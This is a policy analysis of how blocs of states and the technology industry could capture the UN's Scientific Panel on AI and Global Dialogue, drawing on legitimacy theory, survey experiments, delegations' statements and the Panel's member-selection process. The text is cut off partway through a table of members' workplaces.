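# Legitimacy and impartiality of UN AI institutions: how blocs and industry can capture them, and which rules prevent it

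## The UN's AI bodies and the meaning of legitimacy, impartiality and capture

The United Nations has two standing bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence about AI once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325.

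Neither body can give orders to a government or a company. The Panel can provide a description of AI's benefits and dangers that rival powers, poorer countries and small states all accept as a starting point, but only if they believe that nobody has slanted it to favor one side. That belief will matter more if states take up the global framework on AI risk, with independent oversight, that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in Barbados in November 2026.

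### From an advisory body to the 2027 review

Guterres began with a temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked for twelve months from 26 October 2023 and had 39 members from 33 countries (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*). Members served in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or an employer. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the declaration of the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. The members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. The body's proposed remedies included a scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue, where states could also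 tell one another about serious AI incidents.

Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024. The Compact's AI chapter, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reproduces in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, commits governments to setting up the two bodies but gives almost no detail on how they should work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks that settled those details, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote eleven months after the Compact.

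The final arrangement was smaller than the advisers had planned. Under Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel writes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it sees a need. The advisers had also wanted quarterly digests. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its topics include safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software, but not the exchange of incident reports.

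The resolution sets three limits on the new bodies. The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research, so it has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data. Its report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may write that a safeguard often fails in tests but may not tell governments to require a better one. Both bodies must also leave out military AI, which is hard to separate from civilian AI because a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a bank's security team and to an army. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised this dual-use problem within weeks of the resolution being adopted without a vote. It judged the new bodies "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas if governments use them well.

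The Assembly appointed the Panel's members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026, over an objection from the United States. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 covers seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security, human rights and children. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

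Five days later the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting's main written product is the co-chairs' summary, which records what people said and where they seemed to agree. The co-chairs draft it themselves and the resolution does not require any state to approve it, so it commits nobody.

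The proposal from Barbados would go beyond assessment and discussion. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words that Arab News quoted. The UN's own news service, in a report that ran as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), has Guterres asking them only to "begin discussions". It lists six elements:

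- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice

The list names no overseer. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). It is unclear how oversight can be independent and credible without some authority over the companies it examines, and the summit did not settle this. The hosts issued a political appeal, as the summit was never meant to produce a negotiated text. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte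 der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the proposal.

Both bodies face a test of their own in 2027. The Compact provides for a high-level review during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September, and under the resolution the continuation of the two bodies' terms "may be considered and decided upon" there. The wording is permissive. It does not oblige the Assembly to decide anything, and it does not state what happens if the Assembly stays silent. (Chatham House dates the review to 2028. The session runs into that year, but the UN's published plans put the meeting in 2027.)

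The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which then feed into the review. The President of the Assembly is also to appoint two diplomats by September 2027 to settle how the review will run, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. A government that wants to strengthen, weaken or close the Panel therefore has several chances to influence the review before any vote.

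### Legitimacy, impartiality and independence

Arguments about these bodies often confuse four terms that mean different things. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, distinguishes two senses of legitimacy for international institutions. An institution is legitimate in one sense if it has the right to rule, and in the other if people believe it has that right.

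Normative legitimacy is a body's right to the authority it claims. The Panel has a good claim to assess evidence on AI because the UN General Assembly, which includes nearly all the world's states, gave it that task. It would have no right to order a company to withdraw a model, since nobody gave it that power.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among governments and publics, that the right exists. The Panel's position is weaker here. When the Assembly met to appoint the experts, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China (a negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries), regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the UN's official press account of the meeting, records both statements.

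Governments also disagree about what legitimacy rests on. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has it because the whole world is represented there, and added that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and a group of other states, told the Assembly that the Panel's scientific excellence and independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". The British representative emphasised trust in the Panel's independence and rigour, and asked the experts to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement. If representation is enough, the Panel is already legitimate, but on the European and British view it must still earn legitimacy through the way it works. The European and British view seems the safer assumption, because having a seat in the Assembly did not stop the United States from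 rejecting the whole enterprise.

Impartiality means treating the parties' interests even-handedly when judging evidence or making decisions. For example, an impartial working group would hold a safety test from a Chinese laboratory to the same standard as one from an American laboratory, and report the failures of both in the same terms.

Independence is freedom from outside direction, whether by states, companies or the UN itself. The UN states in its FAQ that the Panel's secretariat, the staff who organise its work, does not direct the science, and that the findings need no UN review or approval. Gill coordinates that secretariat and also presented the Bridgetown framework to the press, so the organisation that houses the Panel is promoting a policy that the Panel's findings may bear on. This is not evidence of interference, but it shows why independence from governments and companies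 alone would not be enough.

A body can be independent and still partial. For example, 40 scientists who take instructions from nobody but all test AI models in English could honestly conclude that a model is safe while missing how it behaves in Hausa or Haitian Creole. In a brief released the day before the Bridgetown summit, the Panel stressed the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, because models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many of them. A wider mix of members and evidence might reduce this kind of bias, but rules against outside pressure would not.

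A body can also be impartial and still be mistrusted. Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel but told the Assembly that it had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Even if this member weighed every paper fairly for three years, Ukraine would have no easy way of knowing it and would have reason to go on doubting. The American complaint concerns whether the UN should be doing this work at all, so even a perfectly balanced report would not answer it.

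An institution can depend on its funders without being biased. Chatham House reported that the UN office supporting the two bodies would apparently rely on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. The Panel might still be fair for years, but its fairness would depend on donors choosing not to use their influence, and outsiders would be right to want a stronger safeguard.

### Capture, and how to tell it from influence

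Capture is the lasting redirection of a body from its mandate towards the interests of one group of states or companies. The idea comes from the economics of national regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated, because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, above all keep out competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A handful of airlines each stand to gain a great deal from such a policy, while the cost is spread over millions of passengers, none of whom loses enough to organise against it.

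Later scholars thought it had become too easy to allege capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone making the charge should first state what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and then show that the industry acted to cause this shift. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulator is still useful but less so than it should be. Weak capture is the more likely danger for a scientific panel, which can lose some chapters or findings and still publish a useful report.

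Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods examined capture in international rule-making in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009). They expected it where rules are made in closed forums with few participants, but they did not think open forums were enough to prevent it. The people who stand to lose must also have the information and the means to press their case. UN forums could therefore still be captured, although they are about as open as any in international politics. Gill, citing the World Bank, said before Bridgetown that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital incidents and low-income countries have six. A delegation with no such expertise at home can take part in the Dialogue and still be unable to tell when a proposal works against it.

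Delegations and companies are expected to lobby, so lobbying alone does not show capture. Under a test adapted from Carpenter and Moss to cover blocs of states as well as companies, capture requires an identifiable beneficiary, a traceable means of influence (votes, nominations, money, staff or control of information) and a departure from the body's mandate. The departure must also persist, since a single bad paragraph is a mistake or a compromise.

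At the February meeting, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". In November the Panel published a thematic brief on capacity-building, which plainly benefits developing countries. Any influence this request had was ordinary, because China made it in a public speech in the General Assembly and the Panel stayed within its mandate. The resolution itself provides that the work of both bodies should inform capacity-building.

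Suppose instead that the annual report's treatment of risks shrank to a page or two for several years running because members close to one bloc had privately agreed to block anything longer. The same enthusiasm for capacity-building would then be part of a capture, because the mandate covers opportunities, risks and impacts together. Similarly, a company's gift to the secretariat creates an interest and a possible route to capture, but there is no capture until the gift skews the work. The resolution calls for such contributions to be made public, which at least lets outsiders look for a connection between the gift and the work.

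The test compares a body's conduct with its mandate, so it cannot detect problems in the mandate itself. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, for example, so the test cannot count that exclusion as a departure. Yet the exclusion is convenient for the countries and companies Guterres described in Bridgetown, where he warned that only two countries and a few companies hold most of the power to turn AI into a weapon. If powerful states get what they want while a body's terms are being drafted, they have no need to capture it afterwards. The framework that Guterres has asked for does not yet have a text, so the questions about interest and route apply first to its negotiations, with the public interest as the standard in place of a mandate.

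## What makes governments and publics see an international body as impartial

Outsiders rarely see how an expert group reaches its conclusions. A diplomat who reads the Panel's report cannot tell whether a risk is missing because the evidence was weak or because someone persuaded the Panel to leave it out. She has to judge the Panel by other signs, such as who its members are, how they work and whether their earlier findings held up. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed signs that people ought to use, and survey researchers have measured how people respond to some of them.

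### Standards for judging a body from outside

Buchanan and Keohane, who separated the right to rule from the belief in that right, also proposed a test for the right itself. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test, because a tyranny cannot pass on legitimacy that it does not have. Full democracy was too strong a test, since no worldwide electorate exists to control a global institution. Their alternative, the "Complex Standard", has three parts:

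- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights go on consenting to the institution, though not every one of them has to.
- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and keeps to its own declared goals and procedures.
- Outsiders get the information they need to check all this, and to dispute what the institution should be accountable for.

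Of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, the closest to impartiality is integrity, which means that an institution keeps to its declared procedures. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. The political scientist Randall Stone had shown that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its lending standards less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. Outsiders would find this partiality hard to detect because it lay in how the staff and board applied the standards.

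This is why the standard puts so much weight on information. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to someone buying a used car. If the seller will not let a mechanic inspect it, the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Likewise, if an institution keeps refusing to explain itself, outsiders can reasonably presume that it is illegitimate, even if nobody can prove a specific fault. But a right of inspection is little use to a buyer who has no mechanic, so independent groups outside the institution must also be able to check its information and put it in a usable form.

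The standard fits the Panel imperfectly, because Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that make rules and penalize violations, and the Panel does neither. The standard's requirement to do better than the alternatives still applies, because the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that Bengio also chaired, already covers the capabilities and risks of AI. The Panel therefore has to offer something that report doesn't, and the obvious candidates are its wider subject matter and UN-wide membership. The special weight that the standard gives to democracies is a bigger problem. There is a good philosophical case for it, but China and Saudi Arabia have the same vote in the General Assembly as Costa Rica, and they are unlikely to accept a standard that discounts their consent.

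In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues compared efforts to apply science to problems of environment and development. They concluded that scientific advice is likely to influence what people do when those concerned see it as salient (relevant to the decision at hand), credible (based on adequate evidence and argument) and legitimate. By legitimate they meant that the experts had worked without bias and had treated opposing views and interests fairly. This meaning is narrower than a right to rule and close to what impartiality means here.

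Their more useful claim is that improving one of these qualities can damage another. Suppose the Panel lets finance ministries help write its questions about jobs. The answers will be more relevant to those ministries, but trade unions may suspect that officials steered the findings. Or suppose the Panel accepts only peer-reviewed studies. That would protect its credibility but leave out much of what people know about AI in countries where few researchers publish. Cash and colleagues found that the more effective efforts managed the boundary between experts and decision-makers by keeping communication two-way, translating jargon and mediating disputes.

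The same tension ran through the negotiations over the Panel, as described in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who represented the G77 and China in UN talks on AI and is now a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the large technology companies at a distance. Since governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, they adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own procedures. Oweke argues that the Panel would lose its scientific credibility if governments were too involved, but that complete isolation would make its findings irrelevant to policy.

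### Experiments on public confidence

Ordinary surveys are poor at showing why people trust an organisation, because those who already like it tend to think well of everything about it. Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Six groups each read a short statement praising one quality of an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers did this separately for the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the IMF.

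| What the statement praised | Average gain in confidence (points) | Fields where the gain was significant on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 | Security, economy |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 | Economy |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 | Security, economy |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 | Economy |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 | Economy |
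| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 | None |

All six statements raised confidence with the three fields pooled, so neither good procedure nor good results is the only source of public trust. The gains look small, but each came from a single sentence. The largest was about as large as the control group's gap in confidence between the UN on security and the IMF.

An equal say for all members came last, but this does not show that people care little about fair treatment. Dellmuth and colleagues count impartiality, meaning that officials follow the rules consistently and without discrimination, as part of fair procedure. Their statement mentioned only an equal say, however, and members with an equal say can still be partial. Nobody in the experiment was told that an organisation was impartial, so we do not know what effect that would have had.

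None of the statements had a significant effect for climate change. The smaller samples in each field make effects harder to detect, and Dellmuth and colleagues offer several other explanations, two of which lead to opposite predictions for the Panel. One is that people may demand less of organisations that have little power. The UN's climate convention has very little power and the Panel has less, so the Panel's procedures would hardly affect public confidence. The other is that people may respond more to news about organisations they barely know. Most people have presumably never heard of the Panel, so its procedures could matter a great deal.

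The link with power matters for the oversight that Guterres proposed in Barbados, because an overseer would need more authority than the Panel has. In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, a 2017 working paper that became a journal article in 2019, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi tested whether citizens think less of an institution when it gains authority. They surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about global climate policy. Each person read about one of four arrangements. Countries decided either by consensus or by majority, and their decisions took effect either automatically or only after the national legislature ratified them. Each country loses the most control when decisions are made by majority and take effect automatically.

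On average, neither change significantly affected how legitimate people thought the arrangement was. Respondents did understand that more international authority meant less national control. Among those more interested in international politics, greater authority raised perceived legitimacy. Anderson and colleagues also found that people who rated the procedures and performance highly saw the arrangement as more legitimate. This result is a correlation, however, and could partly reflect a general liking for international cooperation.

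A later experiment did find that people had less confidence in organisations with extensive power. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, showed about 2,000 people in each of the same two countries pairs of imaginary organisations that differed in several ways at once. Participants rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. "Extensive" power over member countries lowered confidence by 0.22 points in the United States and 0.18 in Germany, compared with "limited" power. "Some" power made no difference. The wording may explain part of the difference from Anderson and colleagues' results, because a phrase like "extensive power" sounds more threatening than a description of voting rules.

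Procedure affected confidence more than power did. Publishing information about decisions instead of keeping it confidential added about 0.46 points in both the United States and Germany. Giving a say to citizens instead of only to powerful countries added 0.55 in the United States and 0.63 in Germany. Equal benefits for all countries added between 0.3 and 0.4, as did solving the most important problems instead of few of them. Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted that moving from the least to the most attractive combination of features would raise average confidence from 4.2 to 5.9 in Germany and from about 4.3 to 6 in the United States, so even the most attractive design would leave the average respondent only moderately confident.

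Some people doubt an international organisation because of its purpose, and better procedures cannot remove those doubts. American respondents had less confidence in a body that fights climate change than in one that keeps the peace. A mission to reduce poverty raised confidence among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, while supporters of different German parties did not split in this way. If this carries over to AI, a Panel that emphasises development will lose the confidence of some Americans, however fairly it weighs the evidence.

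Transparency looks like the best of the qualities in these experiments for the Panel to focus on. It had a clear effect in both experiments that tested it, and the members can provide it themselves, whereas they cannot easily give the world's citizens a say or distribute the benefits of AI equally.

### What governments asked of the Panel

Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before the Panel published its preliminary report. Thirty-five delegations replied, four of them on behalf of groups. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is a machine-generated transcript that garbles some names and phrases, so it is more reliable for delegations' positions than for their exact words. It includes no statement by the United States, which had objected to the Panel in February.

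Many developing countries judged the Panel by whether it would help them. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked how the Panel would promote access to technology and infrastructure, how countries could finance it, and what could be done about intellectual property barriers. It also asked how the experts would include regional perspectives while staying impartial and avoiding conflicts of interest. India wanted as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks. China called for international cooperation on capacity-building, including open-source AI, and warned against an AI "iron curtain". Russia expected the Panel to work mainly for the "global majority", its term for the non-Western world, and to produce a politically neutral text confined to non-military uses.

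Saint Kitts and Nevis, speaking for the 14 members of the Caribbean Community, focused on the needs of small islands. It described regional work on AI for early disaster warnings, drones to assess storm damage, and a shared centre for data, simulations and training. A Panel that drew its evidence only from large economies could have little to offer these states, even if its findings about AI in general were correct.

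European delegations were more concerned with the Panel's independence. The EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many of its members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. France called complete independence, including from power and money, a precondition for the Panel's work and said it would determine the Panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology, how members and non-members shared the drafting, and how the work would avoid duplicating the *International AI Safety Report*.

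Governments outside Europe were also concerned about companies' influence. Uganda said that the Panel must remain unswayed by "competing national or commercial monopolies" and supported the Panel's disclosure of conflicts of interest. Pakistan asked for safeguards because large technology companies play such a big part in AI research and infrastructure. Morocco observed that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Countries that buy AI systems and cannot test them have a practical reason, as well as a principled one, to want the Panel to be independent of companies.

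These delegations disagree about much else in AI governance, but they support having Panel members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and use a visible method. Nobody objected to the personal-capacity rule, which Ressa called a condition of sitting on the Panel. The EU and Uganda supported controls on conflicts of interest, and the G77 and China raised the same problem. Pakistan and the UK stressed transparent and rigorous methods, Ethiopia asked about gaps in the methodology, and China wanted the Panel to remain open and transparent. All three safeguards match Buchanan and Keohane's recommendations, and transparency also raised confidence in the experiments.

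Support for having experts serve in a personal capacity may be weaker than it appears. At the meeting, Poland and the United Arab Emirates said they were proud of their nationals on the Panel, and Brazil praised its own expert for embodying the approach to AI that Brazil had consistently advocated. These statements do not show that the experts take instructions, but they suggest that governments find it hard to see a compatriot on the Panel as an individual scientist, and a rival government may find it even harder.

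### Where the demands conflict

The clearest disagreement was over whether the Panel should make recommendations. The G77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable" recommendations, and China, Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to recommendations. Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's job. India aligned itself with the G77 statement but warned the Panel against "policy prescription". Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly.

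His answer follows Resolution 79/325, but a small ministry with two officials working on AI may get little from a balanced summary of the literature. The Panel could give it some help, without telling anyone which policies to copy, by reporting what different policies have achieved. For example, it could report whether shared computing centres increased local research in the countries that built them. The EU and the UK seemed to want something similar, since both asked how the Panel would signal that its evidence supported action without exceeding its mandate.

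Governments also used the word "neutral" in different ways. France and Switzerland stressed that experts should be independent of outside interests. Russia asked for political neutrality and, in the same speech, for work that mainly served one large group of countries. One can reasonably argue for both. Oweke points out that industry funds much of AI research and skews it towards commercial applications and away from the effects on society. If existing research also neglects poorer countries, a Panel that only summarises it will repeat that neglect, and giving those countries extra attention would correct a bias.

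The danger is that any bloc can describe its own priorities as a correction. Governments can reasonably influence which questions the Panel studies, but not what it concludes. If they ask the Panel to study whether open-source AI helps poorer countries, the experts can still find that it does not, or that it helps in farming and adds to the risk of cyberattacks. If they expect the Panel to promote open-source AI, they have already decided the answer. Several of the requests made in June, including China's, could be either kind, so the Panel's reply matters more than the request.

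A related problem is that some regions have little data. Indonesia urged the Panel to involve researchers from developing countries and add regional case studies, and Uganda asked how it would bring in African data and expertise. Even the EU, which emphasized scientific integrity, asked how the Panel captures effects where data are scarce. The Panel could include weaker evidence and label it as weaker, which would keep the method the same for everyone. Quietly lowering its standards for some regions would itself be partial.

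Openness and independence also conflict. The Philippines proposed regular exchanges so that states and the Panel could work together on follow-up studies, while the EU wanted the deliberations closed to affiliated organisations. Buchanan and Keohane, citing the political scientist David Stasavage, acknowledge that people who bargain in public tend to posture and may fail to agree. The sensible compromise is to keep the drafting private and publish the rules that govern it.

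By June, the Panel had only partly opened its work to outside scrutiny. Ressa described continuing disclosures of interests, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. The co-chairs also explained that members draft collectively and can register dissent, but neither told the meeting whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Ressa said that members are very transparent about undue influence "among the panel". This may well protect the work, but it does not help a government that already suspects one of the members and cannot check the work itself. Uganda told the meeting that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems, so many of them could not check the Panel's conclusions even if it published its methods.

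### Why public opinion is a weak guide to governments

The experiments and speeches together do not establish that transparency will win over governments as it wins over citizens, because a government and its public can disagree about international bodies, as in the United States. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed the US public about who should govern advanced AI. Respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably, yet they preferred governance by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships. Five months before the study appeared, the US government had voted against appointing the Panel.

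Governments have stakes that survey respondents lack. They nominate experts, pay for the secretariat and may have to change their laws if a finding gains wide acceptance. A government can oppose a body because it believes the body is impartial, since an unbiased report on its own companies would be inconvenient. It can also allege bias that it does not believe in, to weaken a finding before anyone acts on it. People who rate the UN from 0 to 10 in an online questionnaire gain nothing by doing either.

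Half a point of extra confidence, averaged over thousands of citizens, is a meaningful result for public opinion. But an international body may depend on a handful of governments that control the main laboratories, the money or the votes, and an average over citizens doesn't show what would satisfy the US or Chinese government.

The experiments on procedure also cover few countries. Two of the three took place only in Germany and the United States, and none included China, India, Russia or a small island state. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers more countries, with an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The experiment varies whether regulation favours innovation or safety, whether public authorities or companies are in charge, and whether the rules are national or international. It can show whether Indian or Chinese citizens want international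 rules for AI, but it does not test whether disclosure or a published method would lead them to trust the people who write the rules.

Speeches in the General Assembly are limited evidence of trust, because diplomats speak on instructions and for the record, and praising an independent Panel doesn't commit their governments to anything. Governments' later actions will be more informative. In June, Bengio asked the delegations to keep funding the Panel's in-person meetings. Unconditional money from several rival camps would be a modest sign of trust, although donors may also be hoping for influence. A government's acceptance of a finding that hurt its own companies or contradicted its own policy would be stronger evidence.

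## Choosing the experts: nominations, quotas and who is really represented

Governments' only formal decision on who would sit on the Panel was a single General Assembly vote on a list of 40 names, held on 12 February 2026. UN officials had already turned down more than 2,500 other applicants. Their selection decided far more than the vote did, and outsiders know very little about it.

### How 2,600 applicants became 40 members

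The diplomats who designed the Panel first planned to share this power more widely. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized early consultations with governments, proposed a selection committee to oversee nominations. By May 2025 the proposed committee had 20 seats, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. States would nominate and elect ten members, the Secretary-General would name the other ten, and the committee would appoint the Panel. A June draft from the UN General Assembly dropped the committee and asked the Secretary-General to recommend a "closed list" of 40. The word "closed" was later removed, but the Secretary-General would still recommend the list.

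The G77 and China make up more than two-thirds of the Assembly, so they could probably have won most of the committee's elected seats and used them to favour their own candidates. But people outside the UN's staff would have seen how the committee made its choices. Some governments wanted even more control than the committee offered. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reported Iran's declaration that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

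The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, asked for an online form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. Anyone except a UN employee could apply without a government's permission, which matters for scientists who are on bad terms with their own government. But the post is unpaid, and Bengio told the Assembly in June that most members were attending two or three meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts. These conditions favour a professor at a rich university over a lecturer with a heavy teaching load or a consultant who bills by the day.

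Governments could also nominate candidates. The resolution required the Secretary-General to give these nominations "due consideration" but did not define the term. It is unclear how many of the 40 members had government backing, though according to Ukraine the Russian member did.

According to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three bodies then carried out an "independent review" of the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. This was the main filter, and about one applicant in 65 ended up on the Panel. The reviewers may well have been independent of governments, but all three bodies belong to the UN system. The digital technology office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so it helped pick the experts it now supports. Officials in that position could favour people they find easy to work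 with, even if no government or company asks them to.

Guterres made the final selection and had to balance disciplines, regions, levels of development and gender (he chose 19 women and 21 men). Once he had chosen two Germans, for example, a third had no chance. A strong applicant could therefore be rejected because of who else was chosen, and a Secretary-General who wanted to exclude someone could easily give balance as the reason.

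He announced the names on 4 February, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. When the Assembly voted eight days later, 117 states were in favour, the United States and Paraguay were against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. States could not reject individual names, so Ukraine, which objected to one expert, abstained on all 40. But the all-or-nothing vote has a strong advantage. If the Assembly had voted on each expert separately, blocs could have traded votes or punished scientists for awkward findings, and members hoping for a second term would have had reason to please those blocs.

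### The complaint about transparency

The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the Panel, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

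Her complaint about transparency is partly right. The UN published the criteria, the dates of the call, the number of applicants and the names of those selected. Its FAQ on the Panel does not explain how the reviewers scored candidates, how they traded expertise against balance, how many they shortlisted or what difference a government's nomination made. As a result, nobody can use the published material to prove or disprove that officials favoured a friendly government's candidate.

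More openness would probably not have changed the American vote, but it might have helped with governments such as Ukraine, which objected to a single appointment. The UN could publish the number of shortlisted candidates by region and field, the weight of each criterion and the names of the members whom governments nominated. None of this would identify the unsuccessful applicants, who have a reasonable claim to privacy.

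### The limit of two per nationality or affiliation

No more than two members may share a nationality, and no more than two may share an affiliation. The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June 2025 limited only nationality and included an instruction for the Secretary-General to consider states' nominations. A new draft three weeks later limited only affiliation and left out the instruction. The final resolution included both limits and the instruction. This looks like a bargain between governments that wanted to influence the selection and governments that wanted to keep it scientific, though the drafts don't record who asked for what.

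The limit on affiliation prevents one company from supplying three researchers with French, Indian and Kenyan passports, and the limit on nationality prevents the United States from supplying twenty professors from twenty universities.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have each reached the limit of two members, as have Princeton University and ETH Zürich, a Swiss university. Every other country on the list has one member, and the remaining 156 UN member states have none, so most governments have to trust other countries' scientists.

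The rule counts France and Germany separately, as it does all countries, so it does not limit how many Panel members come from one bloc. Ten members, a quarter of the Panel, are nationals of EU countries, which make up 14% of the UN's membership. Nineteen come from the G77 and China, which make up 69%. Neither group has a majority by itself, and a bloc's nationals need not agree with one another, but the rule would do little to reassure a government worried about blocs.

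Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist, feared that the limit might exclude outstanding people, especially those with two nationalities or several employers, while powerful states could still quietly influence appointments. That influence seems the more serious problem. The 2,600 applicants were bound to include good alternatives for most seats, but the limit does not restrict how a government lobbies for the one or two places it can get.

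### Where the members work

Panel members can be counted by nationality or by where they work. The second count uses the country of each member's current main post, according to their biography on the UN's page. A country does not count just because a member studied or founded an institute there. This count excludes members whose biography gives no work location, or lists posts in two countries without showing which is the main one.

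Two members are listed as US nationals. By the second method, seven belong to the United States:

| Member | Listed nationality | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University |
| Vipin Kumar | United States | University of Minnesota |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
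| Martha Palmer | United States | University of Colorado Boulder |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce and Stanford University |

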